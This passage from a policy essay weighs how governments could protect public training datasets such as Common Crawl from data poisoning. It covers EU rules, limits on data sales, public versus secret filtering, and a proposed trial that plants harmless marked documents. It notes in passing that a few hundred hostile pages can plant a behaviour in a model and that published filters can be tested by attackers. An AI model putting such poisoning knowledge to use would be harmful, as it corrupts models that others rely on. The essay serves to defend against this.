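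Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the poisoning rule in Article 15 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before those dates will mostly be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly.

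Cars are regulated separately. The European Commission's *Article 109* amends the EU's vehicle safety law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A carmaker's duties on poisoned data will therefore depend on rules the Commission has yet to write. Even when fully applied, this approach protects only the customers of regulated companies. Article 15 does not require a developer who finds poisoned data in a public dataset to tell the maintainer.

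### Integrity is a different aim from secrecy

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three goals of information security. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, confidentiality means that outsiders can't read it, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. A public dataset needs integrity and availability but not confidentiality.

Calls to protect training data often concern confidentiality. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) is about firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which build custom exercises and simulated workplaces for AI labs. Dagher cites reporting that six leading Chinese labs spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. He asks the White House to extend a Justice Department programme that restricts sales of Americans' personal data, so that it also bars sales of custom training data to listed Chinese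 developers. Other sales would require customer checks.

Dagher expressly excludes open-source material and publicly available datasets, partly because constitutional free-speech rights and an exemption for "informational materials" limit what the president may restrict. The exemption makes restrictions less likely to reach Common Crawl. But the White House's AI plan already uses similar language, calling high-quality data "a national strategic asset". If officials listed a public dataset as such an asset, some might ask why China can still download it. Blocking foreign users would not repair poisoned pages, and it would exclude people who might have found them.

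Keeping filters secret can also protect a dataset while making it harder to check. Banerjee and Aarne advise companies to keep their filtering methods confidential, so that attackers can't design text that gets through. Olmo 3's developers published theirs, which is why Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments survived. An attacker could run the same test. A public project probably has to accept this risk, because users can't check whether hidden filters discard mathematics or a minority dialect.

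Dagher's article contains another argument against designation, though Dagher does not use it that way. If progress now depends more on custom exercises than on scraped text, public datasets may be becoming less critical. That seems only half right, because developers buy the exercises to improve a base model, which still gets most of its general knowledge from the web.

### The threat from access rules

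Some critics think the main danger to public data is legal. ITIF argues that restrictive rules could push AI development towards more permissive countries. American courts have generally let crawlers collect pages that are not behind a password or similar barrier. In the European Union, organisations need a lawful basis to process personal data even from public pages, and people may be able to demand its erasure. Copyright holders there can opt out of data mining with a machine-readable signal, which developers must respect.

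ITIF points out that American organisations produced 40 notable foundation models in 2025, compared with 15 from Chinese organisations and 3 from European ones. It treats access to data as one of several possible causes. The comparison is weak evidence that access to data explains the gap, because American companies also had far more money and computing power.

A better reason for the worry is that access rules may remove more human-written pages than AI-written ones. Suppose a crawler starts with 100 recent pages, 35 of them AI-written, as in Pew's estimate. If the owners of half the human-written pages opt out and all the AI-written pages stay, the crawler keeps 35 AI-written pages and about 32 human-written ones, and the AI share rises from 35% to 52%. Real opt-outs are less lopsided, but newspapers and authors have more reason to object than spammers do. Rules that protect writers could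 therefore speed up contamination even without sabotage.

ITIF proposes a legal safe harbour for developers who respect opt-out signals and filter out sensitive personal information. It also describes technical tools that would let website owners allow search engines but refuse AI training, or demand payment from crawlers. These tools are more precise than a blanket block, but payment favours large companies such as OpenAI, which can buy licences, over nonprofits that earn nothing from the archives they give away. Exemptions for public archives would help more with this problem than designation, which gives an archive no right to copy anyone's pages.

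Poisoning remains a separate problem from loss of access, because adding a few hundred hostile pages to a dataset can plant a specific behaviour in a model, whereas losing many ordinary pages makes the dataset smaller. A government that worried only about access might keep its archives large but leave them easy to tamper with.

### What would decide between them

The lighter measures already cover most of what designation offers. Keepers need money to publish hashes, but they don't need to be designated. ANCHOR-CI can host confidential meetings, and binding duties would need a statute with or without designation. Designation would mainly add priority for emergency help and government intelligence, and perhaps a stronger claim on future budgets.

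A trial could show whether keepers need those extras. A government could pay Common Crawl, Wikimedia and one image-list keeper to provide hashes, mirrors and safer snapshots for two years, and bring all three into a reporting channel with the large developers. With everyone's consent, a test team would then plant harmless marked documents in some of the collections and tell one developer about them. The team would measure how long the warning took to reach the keeper and how many other developers removed the documents.

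If most developers acted within weeks, the lighter measures would be enough for known poison. If companies kept findings to themselves, the remedy would be a legal duty to report. If the channel worked but intelligence agencies withheld the names of hostile domains from unlisted organisations, keepers would have a concrete reason to seek a listing, though supporters would still have to meet the test of debilitating harm. Results from such a trial would help officials decide whether to extend ANCHOR-CI when its initial term ends in mid-2028.
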